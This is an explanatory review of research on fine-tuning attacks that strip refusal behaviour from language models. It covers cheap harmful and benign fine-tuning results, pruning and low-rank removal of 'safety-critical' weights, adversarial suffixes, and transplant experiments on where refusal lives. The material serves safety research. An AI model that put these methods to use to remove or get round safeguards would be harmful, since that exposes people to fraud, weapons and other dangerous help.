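# Why cheap fine-tuning removes the safety behaviour of language models: explanations from the structure of the weights

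## What fine-tuning attacks do and what needs explaining

Developers train most chat models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with fraud or making a weapon. A small amount of further training can undo this. In one published case, ten examples costing less than twenty cents to train on were enough. The resulting models often do arithmetic, answer exam questions and hold a conversation about as well as before. Researchers call such training a fine-tuning attack when someone does it on purpose. Benign fine-tuning, the training on harmless data that companies routinely do to fit a model to their own task, can also weaken refusals, and the companies may never notice. Researchers have reproduced both effects many times since 2023 but still disagree about why so little training is enough to cause them.

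### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict each next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. After each batch of text, an algorithm computes the gradient, which measures how fast the prediction error would grow if each weight increased slightly. The algorithm then moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. After many such steps, the model can continue almost any kind of text. It has learned harmful material along with the rest, and it does not consistently refuse requests.

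Alignment training comes next. Its two most common methods, according to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, are instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good answers. In RLHF, people compare answers, and training then pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. For safety, developers include harmful requests and reward refusals. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, stress that this training does not remove harmful knowledge from the aligned model and only teaches it not to respond.

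Fine-tuning runs the same machinery on a new and usually small set of examples. Write θ for the weights of the aligned model, *u* for the request in each example and *a* for its target answer. Training then looks for a change Δθ that minimises

−Σ log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *u*ᵢ ; θ + Δθ),

which means making the target answers as probable as possible. The formula has no term for the old behaviour. Refusals survive only if the steps that fit the new examples happen to leave them alone.

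Nearly all current language models are transformers. Inside a transformer, each token has an internal state that is updated from layer to layer, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with MLP layers, which process each token's state separately through a row of hidden units, or neurons. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its result to it. The weights are stored in matrices inside these layers, and a weight entry is a single number in such a matrix.

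A list of numbers can also be treated as a point in space, so the residual stream has directions. In 2024 researchers found a direction that strongly influences refusal. When they blocked it, models complied with harmful requests. Newer models seem to use more than one such direction, according to follow-up work reviewed in *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on protecting open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download).

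Changing every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, and most cheap fine-tuning avoids it with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, give a short account of how it works. A layer with weight matrix *W* turns an input *x* into *Wx*. LoRA freezes *W* and learns an addition to it, so that the output becomes

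*h* = *Wx* + *BAx*,

where *A* has only a few rows and *B* equally few columns. That small number is the rank. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million entries; an addition of rank 8 needs 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. Any matrix splits into rank components, simple pieces that are each the product of one column and one row, and an addition of rank 8 contains at most eight of them. It is a clue of sorts that refusals can disappear under so restricted a change, although LoRA also works well for many tasks that have nothing to do with safety.

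### Counting refusals

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The simplest way to count successes is to search the answers for stock refusal phrases. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) treat an attack as successful when the answer contains none of these phrases. This method counts garbled answers as successes, and it can miss harmful answers that include a refusal phrase. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) noticed that models sometimes called a request illegal and then answered it anyway, so they added a check by hand.

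Other studies use a second language model to judge the answers. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 against the developers' own usage policies, and their "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers rated 5. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses StrongREJECT, a test whose judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is. A useless answer therefore scores low even if it contains no refusal. These measures agree only partly. When Hossain and colleagues compared StrongREJECT with three other safety tests on tampered models, the correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.71. A rate of 90% in one paper therefore can't be compared directly with a score of 0.8 in another, and comparisons are safest within a single study.

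### The first demonstrations

Four papers established in October and November 2023 that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety behaviour. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and trained Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, directly. Training the Llama model on ten examples took only five gradient steps. Yang and colleagues used 100 examples on eight open-weight models from five organisations. Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned models up to the largest Llama 2, which has 70 billion weights, but did not publish their data or exact method. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, then showed that GPT-4, the most capable model of the time, was no better protected.

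| Study | Model | Training | Harmful requests answered before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 examples, under $0.20 | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 100 examples, one GPU-hour | 0% | 99.5% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | under $200, one GPU | 5% | 99.4% |
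| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 examples, under $245 | 6.8% | 94.9% |

The GPT-4 figure is based on just 59 test requests and includes answers that were only partly harmful. Even so, the change is far too large to be due to chance.

The attacks barely changed the models' skills. Across six tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and reading, none of the eight models that Yang and colleagues attacked lost more than about a point on average. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, the 70-billion-weight Llama went from 0.62 to 0.63 and GPT-4 from 0.820 to 0.813. GPT-4 kept its level of performance even though a weaker model had written the target answers in its fine-tuning data. The training had evidently changed which requests the model would answer much more than it had changed its abilities.

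### Newer models and fine-tuning services

The compute and data needed for these attacks kept falling. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from Llama 3 8B in one minute and from the 70B version in half an hour, on a single GPU, whereas comparable work in 2022 had taken hundreds of GPU-hours. *Fool's Gold* cites a more recent method that needs one unlabelled prompt.

TamperBench is the broadest recent test of open-weight models. Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack on 21 models with up to 8 billion weights. For each, they searched for the worst outcome that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. Every model ended above 0.74 on StrongREJECT, including five variants that other researchers had deliberately hardened. The models started from different scores (Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any attack), so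 the same final score can reflect very different amounts of damage. In smaller trials on bigger models, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, which gave no sign that size protects a model.

OpenAI tried the same on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reduced the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to close to 0% while maintaining its scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

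Customers of closed models never see the weights. They upload a file of examples, and the company runs the training. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) explains that the provider does not repeat the expensive RLHF stage afterwards, and so implicitly assumes that refusals will survive. Refusals have often not survived. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4.1 without refusals that took less than an hour to make. But providers have added protections. After the report by Zhan and colleagues, OpenAI began filtering some harmful inputs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that benign fine-tuning made GPT-4o-mini slightly safer but made the open-weight models in the same study less safe. They suspect that OpenAI's service has hidden safeguards. Results from such services thus reflect both the weights and whatever the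 company does around them, so the open-weight results are better evidence about causes.

### Damage from harmless data

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with ordinary answers. One pass over Alpaca raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8%, and one pass over Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. The rate for Llama-2-7b-Chat rose from under 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. Both models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reports a much bigger effect on GPT-4, whose mean harmfulness score rose from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5 after training on data innocuous enough to pass OpenAI's filter.

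Fraser and colleagues tested how far figures like these can be trusted. They removed safety-related questions from the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, cut the two to equal size, and trained two small open-weight models on each. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed (the starting value for the chance elements in training), and saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. Together with one further experiment, this produced 150 copies. A judge model then marked their answers to 440 unsafe instructions.

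Harmfulness rose in every case, but the size of the increase depended partly on chance. After four passes over Dolly, one Llama model might answer 73% of the unsafe requests and another trained the same way might answer 82%. A researcher with one run per dataset could easily rank two datasets in the wrong order.

In a further experiment, Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions and then trained it on those. The questions and training procedure stayed the same, but harmfulness rose far less than with the original answers, and it fell after one pass over the self-written Dolly answers. They conclude that the novelty of the content, rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning, causes the damage. A simpler explanation may be that a model already gives its own answers a high probability, so the gradients are probably small and the weights change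 less.

It is also unclear which versions of the models Fraser and colleagues started from. They describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the names they list, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, are those of the pretrained versions. A pretrained model can look safe because it follows instructions badly, which is how Hossain and colleagues explain the low score of a pretrained Mistral model. If Fraser and colleagues started from the pretrained versions, part of the rise might come from better instruction-following rather than a loss of refusals. The results of Qi and colleagues do not have this problem because their models had extensive safety training.

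Training data can be harmless in content and still be designed to weaken a model's safety behaviour. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, used 1,000 such examples to weaken the safety of 16 models, including Gemini and GPT models. They checked that plain fine-tuning does not account for the effect, so their result is weak evidence about what an ordinary customer should expect. But it shows that a filter for harmful text cannot catch every dataset that weakens safety.

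### Losing refusals and gaining knowledge

A model that no longer refuses harmful requests is not necessarily good at carrying them out. Fraser and colleagues found that as the Llama model refused fewer requests for hate speech, the toxicity of its answers hardly increased. The judge counted some innocuous answers as compliance.

Wallace and colleagues treat removing refusals and training a model in a dangerous field as separate projects. For the second, they assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and trained gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity with OpenAI's best methods. The model improved in biology but still fell short of o3, an earlier closed model, on most of the tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it also did not reach the company's "High" level, which in biology means that a model could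 give novices real help in creating known threats. Cheap attacks belong to the first project, since they release what the model already has. A safeguard that keeps dangerous material out of the model therefore has to be considered separately from one that works by refusal.

### The facts an explanation has to fit

Fine-tuning on very few examples can remove refusals well beyond the cases in those examples. Yang and colleagues found that refusals also vanished for kinds of request that were absent from the training data. Training in English also removed refusals in Chinese and French. Ten or a hundred examples cannot cover all these cases individually, so the explanation must involve something that many different refusals share and that a few gradient steps can change.

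Harmless data can have the same effect, usually in a weaker form. Lessons in giving harmful answers therefore cannot be the whole story.

Refusals can fall much further than skills, but clumsy attacks damage skills badly too. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on lost skill, one Qwen model fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) reports a more moderate loss. Fine-tuning cut the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 98.4% to 24.9%, and the refusals of five other models by varying amounts, but it also lowered the six models' general performance by 13.4% on average. A direct edit to the weights that disables the refusal direction reduced refusals about as well and lowered performance by only 2.2%. The loss of skill thus looks like a side effect of the training, not a necessary result of losing refusals.

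A little safety training quickly restores refusals. Gong and colleagues realigned fine-tuned models with a small dataset. Safety examples also help during the attack. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 of them into the 100 harmful examples used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the harmfulness rate was 23.0%, lower than the 91.8% without them but still well above the original 1.8%.

Datasets also differ greatly in their effect. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the malicious attacks in TamperBench averaged 0.85 and the benign ones 0.35. Training on answers the model had written itself did far less damage than training on human answers to the same questions. Anyone who claims that any further training wears refusals away would have to explain why the rate varies so much between datasets.

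Wei and colleagues looked for the smallest set of "safety-critical links", weights that matter for refusal but little for general ability. They wrote that if there were few such links, this "may help explain why safety mechanisms remain brittle" and might also explain "why low-cost fine-tuning attacks have been so successful".

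## The view that safety depends on a few weights

Refusing a request takes several abilities. To refuse to explain how to commit fraud, a model must understand the request, recognise that fraud is illegal, and write an answer that declines. Wei and colleagues point out that ordinary conversation uses many of the same abilities. If only a few weights are used solely for refusal, changing them could disable refusal and leave everything else working.

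The idea fits several known facts. Refusals of many kinds, in several languages, could fail together if they all depended on the same few weights. Skills would survive because they depend on other weights. A little safety training could restore refusals because only a few weights would need repair.

### Scoring each weight

To find the links, Wei and colleagues needed a number for how much each weight matters to a given behaviour. They took one from research on pruning, the practice of deleting unimportant weights to make a network smaller. The score, SNIP, starts from a request and an answer. Let *L* be the model's loss on that pair, −log *p*(answer | request), the same quantity that fine-tuning minimises. The score of a weight entry *W*ᵢⱼ is then

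*I*(*W*ᵢⱼ) = | *W*ᵢⱼ × ∂*L*/∂*W*ᵢⱼ |.

The second factor is the gradient. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −*W*ᵢⱼ, so the loss changes by roughly −*W*ᵢⱼ times the gradient. The score is the absolute value of this estimate, which is inexact because the gradient changes as this weight and others are set to zero.

Wei and colleagues take the absolute value of the score for each of 128 pairs before averaging, so that a weight's opposite effects on two answers do not cancel out. A weight therefore also scores highly if deleting it would make refusals *more* likely.

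Each weight gets two scores. For the safety score, the pairs are harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, with refusals that Llama-2-7B-chat had written itself. For the utility score, they are everyday instructions and answers from a cleaned version of Alpaca, without the safety-related ones. In each row of each matrix, Wei and colleagues mark the entries with the highest safety scores and, separately, those with the highest utility scores. The safety-critical links are the entries in the first set but not in the second:

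*S* = *S*(safety) − *S*(utility),

where the minus sign stands for set difference. Wei and colleagues call these entries "neurons", though they are not hidden units.

A matrix of six entries is enough to show the procedure. Suppose a layer has the weights

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Row 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.9 |

and that the gradients, ignoring their signs, have the sizes below.

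| Weight | Gradient on refusals | Safety score | Gradient on ordinary answers | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

If we take the top two entries in each row, the safety set is 0.8 and −0.5 from the first row and 0.3 and −0.9 from the second. The utility set is 0.8 and 0.1 from the first row and 0.6 and −0.9 from the second. Only −0.5 and 0.3 are in the safety set but not the utility set. Setting both to zero should change the loss on ordinary answers by at most 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. Deleting the entry with the highest safety score, 0.8, would change that loss by an estimated 0.48, six times as much.

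### The version for rank components

A matrix can also store a behaviour in a pattern that runs across many entries, and a list of single entries may miss it. Wei and colleagues therefore built a second method for rank components. They run the refusals through the model and record the outputs of each layer. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the few directions that account for most of those outputs. They do the same for ordinary answers. If Π(s) is the projection onto the main refusal directions and Π(u) the projection onto the main utility directions, the piece they remove from the matrix is

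Δ*W* = (*I* − Π(u)) Π(s) *W*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. Reading from right to left, *W* produces an output, Π(s) keeps the part of it along the refusal directions, and *I* − Π(u) discards whatever lies along the utility directions. The name for this last step is orthogonal projection.

Suppose each output is just two numbers, the main utility direction is (1, 0) and the main refusal direction is (0.8, 0.6). A refusal with the output (4, 3) lies along the refusal direction. The method subtracts (0, 3) from it, which leaves (4, 0). An ordinary answer with the output (5, 0) becomes (5, −2.4). So the method preserves the part of the output along the utility directions, but it can still change ordinary outputs in other directions.

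Wei and colleagues note that a LoRA addition could make this kind of change, so cheap fine-tuning is at least capable of removing the links.

### Removing the links from Llama 2

Wei and colleagues tested both methods on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-chat. They measured skill as average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of reading, reasoning and science. The table shows some of their most successful removals and the intact 7B model.

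| Model | Removed | Harmful requests answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Nothing | 0% | 0.58 |
| 7B | 0.86% of weight entries | 6% | 0.58 |
| 7B | 2.41% of weight entries | 92% | 0.51 |
| 7B | At most 6 of 4,096 rank components per matrix | 71% | 0.58 |
| 13B | 2.15% of weight entries | 98% | 0.53 |
| 13B | At most 120 of 5,120 rank components per matrix | 41% | 0.61 |
| 13B | A different choice of at most 120 | 91% | 0.52 |

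These results support the main claim that removing under 3% of the weight entries, or about 2.5% of the rank components, raises attack success from 0 to over 90%. It is less clear how much skill the model keeps. Three of the six tests offer two options per question and three offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375 on average. The intact 7B model scored 0.2 above that level, and the removal that raised attack success to 92% lowered its score by 0.07, about a third of that margin. Wei and colleagues wrote in the abstract of an early workshop version that the removal did not significantly affect utility. Their wording in the final abstract, "only mildly impacting utility", fits these scores better.

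The rank result on the 7B model is clearer, because the model answered 71% of harmful requests with no loss of accuracy. But on the 13B model, the rank method got the model to answer 91% of them only when accuracy dropped to 0.52.

The step that separates safety from utility is essential. When Wei and colleagues skipped it and removed the entries with the highest safety scores, the 7B model stopped refusing, but its accuracy fell from 0.58 to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Removing only the top rank component for safety reduced accuracy to 0.38. A model this damaged may not be able to write a proper sentence, but its garbled answers still count as successful attacks. This could inflate the other attack figures too, though probably by much less where accuracy held up.

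Removing fewer weights weakened refusal but did not eliminate it. Wei and colleagues also attacked the models with adversarial suffixes, strings of text that an algorithm finds and appends to a request to make a model comply. Their prepared suffixes never worked on the intact 13B model. After they removed less than 1% of its weight entries, the model still refused most plain requests, but the suffixes succeeded 82% to 92% of the time, and accuracy was 0.60. A model can therefore lose much of its resistance and still look nearly intact in ordinary tests.

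Knowing which parts of a model recognise harm did not help much in finding the links that safety depends on. Wei and colleagues trained a probe on each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes on about half of the heads were more than 95% accurate. Yet for any given loss of skill, removing the heads with the most accurate probes reduced refusals less than removing the links did.

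### How few, and how fixed

These small percentages still amount to many weights. The matrices that Wei and colleagues pruned in the 7B model hold about 6.5 billion weights, so 2.41% is more than 150 million. These weights are also scattered through the whole network. The method ranks weights within each row, so it draws candidates from every row of every matrix and could not have found that refusal is located in one place, even if that were true. The six rank components are also numerous and spread across the network, since the method removes up to six from each of 224 matrices, or up to 1,344 in total.

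*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) cites several later studies with similar results, in which silencing 0.2% to 3% of "safety neurons" almost entirely removed alignment. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) treat this sparsity as a defect and train models to spread refusal over more neurons, but they do not address fine-tuning attacks.

But searches that use different safety data find sets of weights that only partly overlap. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, repeated the SNIP search with ten different sets of safety data on the two Llama 2 models and on one model each from Mistral and Qwen. The entries that all ten searches found made up 28% to 46% of those that at least one search found, and only 15% to 26% once they had removed the utility entries.

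Ten-way agreement is a demanding standard. Ten random selections of a few per cent of the weights would have almost nothing in common, so the score clearly reflects something real. Still, much of the list depends on the examples used, and the weights that supposedly serve only safety are the least stable part of it. This is some evidence against the view that a small, fixed set of weights is behind every refusal. There may be a common core, with each kind of harmful request also involving further weights of its own.

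### Moving refusal into another model

Removing weights shows which ones are necessary for refusal. To find out which are sufficient, researchers have moved parts of a model that refuses into one that does not.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, tested whether a small share of neurons could account for safety behaviour. They gave versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma safety training and kept a copy of each from before the training. While a copy wrote its answers, they replaced the activity of chosen MLP neurons with the activity of the same neurons in the safety-trained model, a form of activation patching. Patching about 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total, recovered over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance on a safety score. Patching random sets of the same size had no effect.

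This is good evidence that a small share of neurons can account for a safety improvement. It does not show that ordinary alignment training improves safety mainly through the MLP layers, because the training method Chen and colleagues chose could only rescale activity in those layers. Around 15,000 of the safety neurons were also key neurons for helpfulness, and copying in their activity from a model trained to be helpful made the safer model less safe.

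In *Localizing Safety Alignment* (August 2026), Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari took pairs of models with the same architecture, one aligned and one meant to be an unaligned base, and replaced chosen weight matrices in the base with those of the aligned model. For each test, they kept 30 harmful requests that the aligned model refused and the base answered, and counted how many the resulting hybrid refused.

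| Test set | First pair, MLP weights | First pair, attention weights | Second pair, MLP weights | Second pair, attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt | 19 | 5 | 21 | 5 |
| SGXSTest | 17 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| AdvBench | 27 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

The MLP weights produced more refusals than the attention weights in all six comparisons. In a larger check on the first pair, the MLP weights produced 61 refusals out of 100 and the attention weights produced 8. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that the top safety and utility entries overlap less in MLP layers than in attention layers.

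However, Zong and colleagues did not account for the number of weights in each type of layer. In the first pair, the MLP layers hold about seven times as many weights as the attention layers, close to the ratio of 61 to 8. In the second pair, they hold about four times as many. The larger check includes a rough control, in which moving five complete layers also restored 8 refusals, whether the layers came from the start, middle or end of the network. Those five layers together hold more weights than all the attention layers, so attention may matter about as much per weight as the rest of the network.

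Other work suggests that attention does matter. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) searches for safety-relevant attention heads, and Li and colleagues cite a finding that disabling a single such head made harmful answers 16 times as frequent. This is compatible with the transplant results, because a head can be necessary for refusal even if attention weights alone cannot produce it.

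### Layers 8 to 11

Zong and colleagues next looked for the layers that mattered most. They divided the MLP layers into groups of four and built up a transplant one group at a time, always adding the group that restored the most refusals. They ran six searches, one for each combination of pair and test set, and layers 8 to 11 were the first group added in every search.

Layers 8 to 11 won four of the six comparisons by only one refusal (7 to 6, 10 to 9, 2 to 1 and 1 to 0). On SGXSTest they only tied, with four other groups at 3 refusals each in the first pair and with every other group at zero in the second. Zong and colleagues broke these ties by counting safe answers that were not refusals. Coming first six times out of six would still be a surprising coincidence if all groups were equally good, and layers 8 to 11 came first again in the 100-request check, where they restored 13 refusals.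 The next best group restored 11, and all the MLP layers together restored 61.

So layers 8 to 11 probably contribute more than their share of the effect, but most of it comes from other layers. In the same check, the second half of the network, which excludes these layers, restored 44 refusals, while the first half restored only 24. In the second pair, the first half did better on two of the three test sets and tied on the third.

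The effect of moving several groups together also differed from the sum of their separate effects. When Zong and colleagues moved the eight groups of the second pair one at a time, they restored one refusal in total on AdvBench, but moving all eight together restored 17. Adding a group sometimes reduced the number of refusals restored. In the first pair, six groups restored 24 refusals on TwinPrompt and all seven restored 19. The models' answers involved some randomness, so a drop of that size may be partly noise. The rise from 1 to 17 is harder to explain as noise, and it suggests that refusal in this pair needs many parts of the network working together, which is difficult to reconcile with the view that refusal depends on a few weights in a few places.

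The transplants also brought over unwanted refusals. Zong and colleagues collected 100 harmless requests that the aligned model of the first pair wrongly refused, and the hybrid with the aligned model's MLP weights refused 33 of them. *RealSafe-R1* (2025), the paper on that aligned model, reports that it refuses both safe and unsafe requests more often than the original model does. The effect of the MLP weights is therefore not limited to harmful requests.

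How much these results show about safety training depends on how well the models in each pair match. The first pair is reasonable, since it compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a version of the same model given about 15,000 examples of safety training. The second is doubtful. Its aligned model comes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, according to both Zong and colleagues and a hosting company's page, Featherless' *skyai798/saferlhf_ultra_sft* (2025). But Zong and colleagues call the base "Llama-3.1-8B", the name of the pretrained model. If they used that model, the transplanted weights carried all of Meta's instruction tuning as well as the safety training, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The jump from 1 refusal to 17 might then partly reflect a model that needs most of its instruction tuning before it can answer properly.

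### From deliberate removal to ordinary training

Even if Wei and colleagues are right that refusal depends on a small share of the weights, it does not follow that fine-tuning attacks work by damaging those weights. Wei and colleagues searched for the weights and then deleted them, which shows one way to disable refusal. Fine-tuning neither searches for these weights nor deletes them, so it may disable refusal in a different way.

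Pruning also differs from fine-tuning in that it removes a few weights entirely, while fine-tuning usually changes a great many slightly. If the deleted weights were of typical size, deleting 2.41% of them would move the model by about 15.5% of the length of the vector of all its weights (the square root of 0.0241 is 0.155). A handful of gradient steps usually moves it much less. The argument from sparsity therefore depends on the change being small, as well as on it involving few weights.

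Fine-tuning on harmful data plausibly changes the few weights that safety depends on, even though a small random change would rarely be concentrated in so small a part of the network. To make a harmful answer more probable, training has to make the refusal the model would otherwise give less probable. Weights with a strong influence on refusal should therefore tend to have large gradients, and training should move them early.

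This view has more difficulty explaining why harmless data weaken refusals, as fine-tuning on Alpaca, the source of the utility data, does. In the toy matrix, the two isolated entries, −0.5 and 0.3, have the smallest gradients on ordinary answers, so a plain gradient step on such answers would move them least. The same is likely in general, because the method rejects entries with high utility scores, and an entry with a high safety score but a low utility score usually has a small gradient on ordinary text. It is therefore odd to attribute the damage to these weights. This objection is weaker, but still holds, for the optimisers that most developers use, because they rescale each weight's steps and so also move weights with small gradients.

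Refusal may not be the only ability that depends on a few weights. Li and colleagues mention research that traces particular languages and facts to small parts of a network. If many abilities depend on few weights, sparsity alone cannot explain why a fine-tuned model stops refusing but can still write French. Wei and colleagues compared safety only with general utility, so their results do not show whether refusal depends on fewer weights than other specific abilities do.

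Researchers have begun to study what fine-tuning changes inside the model. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful training dampened the activity of many neurons that help distinguish harmful requests from benign ones. This fits the view, although the paper concludes that refusal is not a simple on-off state controlled by a fixed set of neurons. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) places the strongest safety-specific effect of benign fine-tuning in the MLP output weights of the final layers, well away from layers 8 to 11. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) froze the layers up to the depth at which they could restore refusal, but an attack with 100 harmful examples still succeeded by changing the layers above. Wei and colleagues had already found that freezing the links they had identified did little to stop fine-tuning, and they suspected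 that training builds new routes around them.

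## The view that alignment is a small change over intact pretrained behaviour

If training can build new routes around the weights that safety depends on, the vulnerability may come less from those weights than from the model's pretrained behaviour. Several researchers have argued that alignment training leaves this behaviour intact, including the harmful parts, and only adds a small change that steers the model away from those parts. An attack would then only have to undo or bypass the change, because the model would already have the harmful skills.

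This view can hold even if the change is spread over the whole network, as long as it is small overall, whereas Wei and colleagues' account requires the change to involve only a few weights.

### Wrappers

Nobody can list everything a real language model has learned, so the clearest tests use toy models. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small transformers to count how often a chosen letter occurs in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the counting questions in pretraining were about *a* and 0.1% were about *b*. They then fine-tuned the model to count only *b*, using strings in which *b* tended to occur exactly once more than *a*. The model could get those strings right by counting *a* as before and adding one, without learning to count *b*.

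The fine-tuned models appear to have done this, since they answered well when new strings kept the pattern and badly when the strings broke it. If *f* is the old ability, the models had learned *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *g* adds one. Jain and colleagues call *g* a wrapper. After they deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, the models counted *a* well again and *b* worse. A probe could also recover the number of *a*s from the models' internal states, so they were still doing the old computation. The effect was clearest at low learning rates (small training steps). Higher rates sometimes damaged the old ability.

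The researchers also retrained the models on the original task to see how fast the old skill returned. It came back within 100 to 1,000 steps in models whose pretraining had included plenty of questions about *b*, and in about 3,000 steps in models whose pretraining had included almost none. A control model that had learned to count *b* instead of *a* in pretraining took 4,500 steps, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. The wrappers that a few deletions could remove were in the models that took about 3,000 steps, roughly a third fewer than the control, and not in the models that recovered fastest.

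A second experiment used text closer to ordinary language. Jain and colleagues pretrained models on simple stories, some with a plot twist, then fine-tuned them not to write twists, and then trained them to write twists again. Another language model judged which stories had twists. In four of six cases, the models fine-tuned not to write twists still wrote them in 31% to 69% of their stories. The other two cases are the fairest test, because the share fell to 12%, the same as for a control model that had never seen a twist.

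| Model | Stories with a twist before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The suppressed skill did come back faster than the control could learn it, though the control was hardly slow.

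If refusal is a wrapper of this kind, fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken it. Ordinary tasks use the skills beneath the wrapper, so training on them rewards answers that come straight from those skills. Jain and colleagues warned that practitioners might accidentally remove a safety wrapper this way. This would explain why benign fine-tuning damages safety, which is hard to account for if safety depends on only a few weights. But it is an extrapolation, since none of the models studied had learned to refuse anything.

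### A signal that only unsafe requests trigger

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, then studied what safety training adds. They built an artificial language in which each input combines a task with an object, much as a real request combines "design" with "bicycle" or "bomb", and only some combinations count as unsafe. They trained small transformers to carry out the safe inputs and give a fixed empty answer to the unsafe ones, and compared the MLP weights before and after this training.

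Let *W* be a weight matrix before safety training and Δ*W* the change that safety training makes, so that the layer now computes *Wx* + Δ*Wx* for an input *x*. The researchers found that Δ*W* has a large effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones, and that its output lies mostly in directions that *W* hardly uses. The left null space of *W* is the set of directions at right angles to every output *W* can produce.

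In a two-dimensional example, the second number of each input is above zero only when the model has detected something unsafe. *W* turns (*x*₁, *x*₂) into (*x*₁ + *x*₂, 0). Its second output is always zero, so that direction is its left null space. Safety training then adds a Δ*W* that turns (*x*₁, *x*₂) into (0, 0.5*x*₂).

| Input | *W* alone | Δ*W* adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe request (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |
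| Unsafe request (3, 2) | (5, 0) | (0, 1) | (5, 1) |
| Disguised unsafe request (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (0, 0) | (5, 0) |

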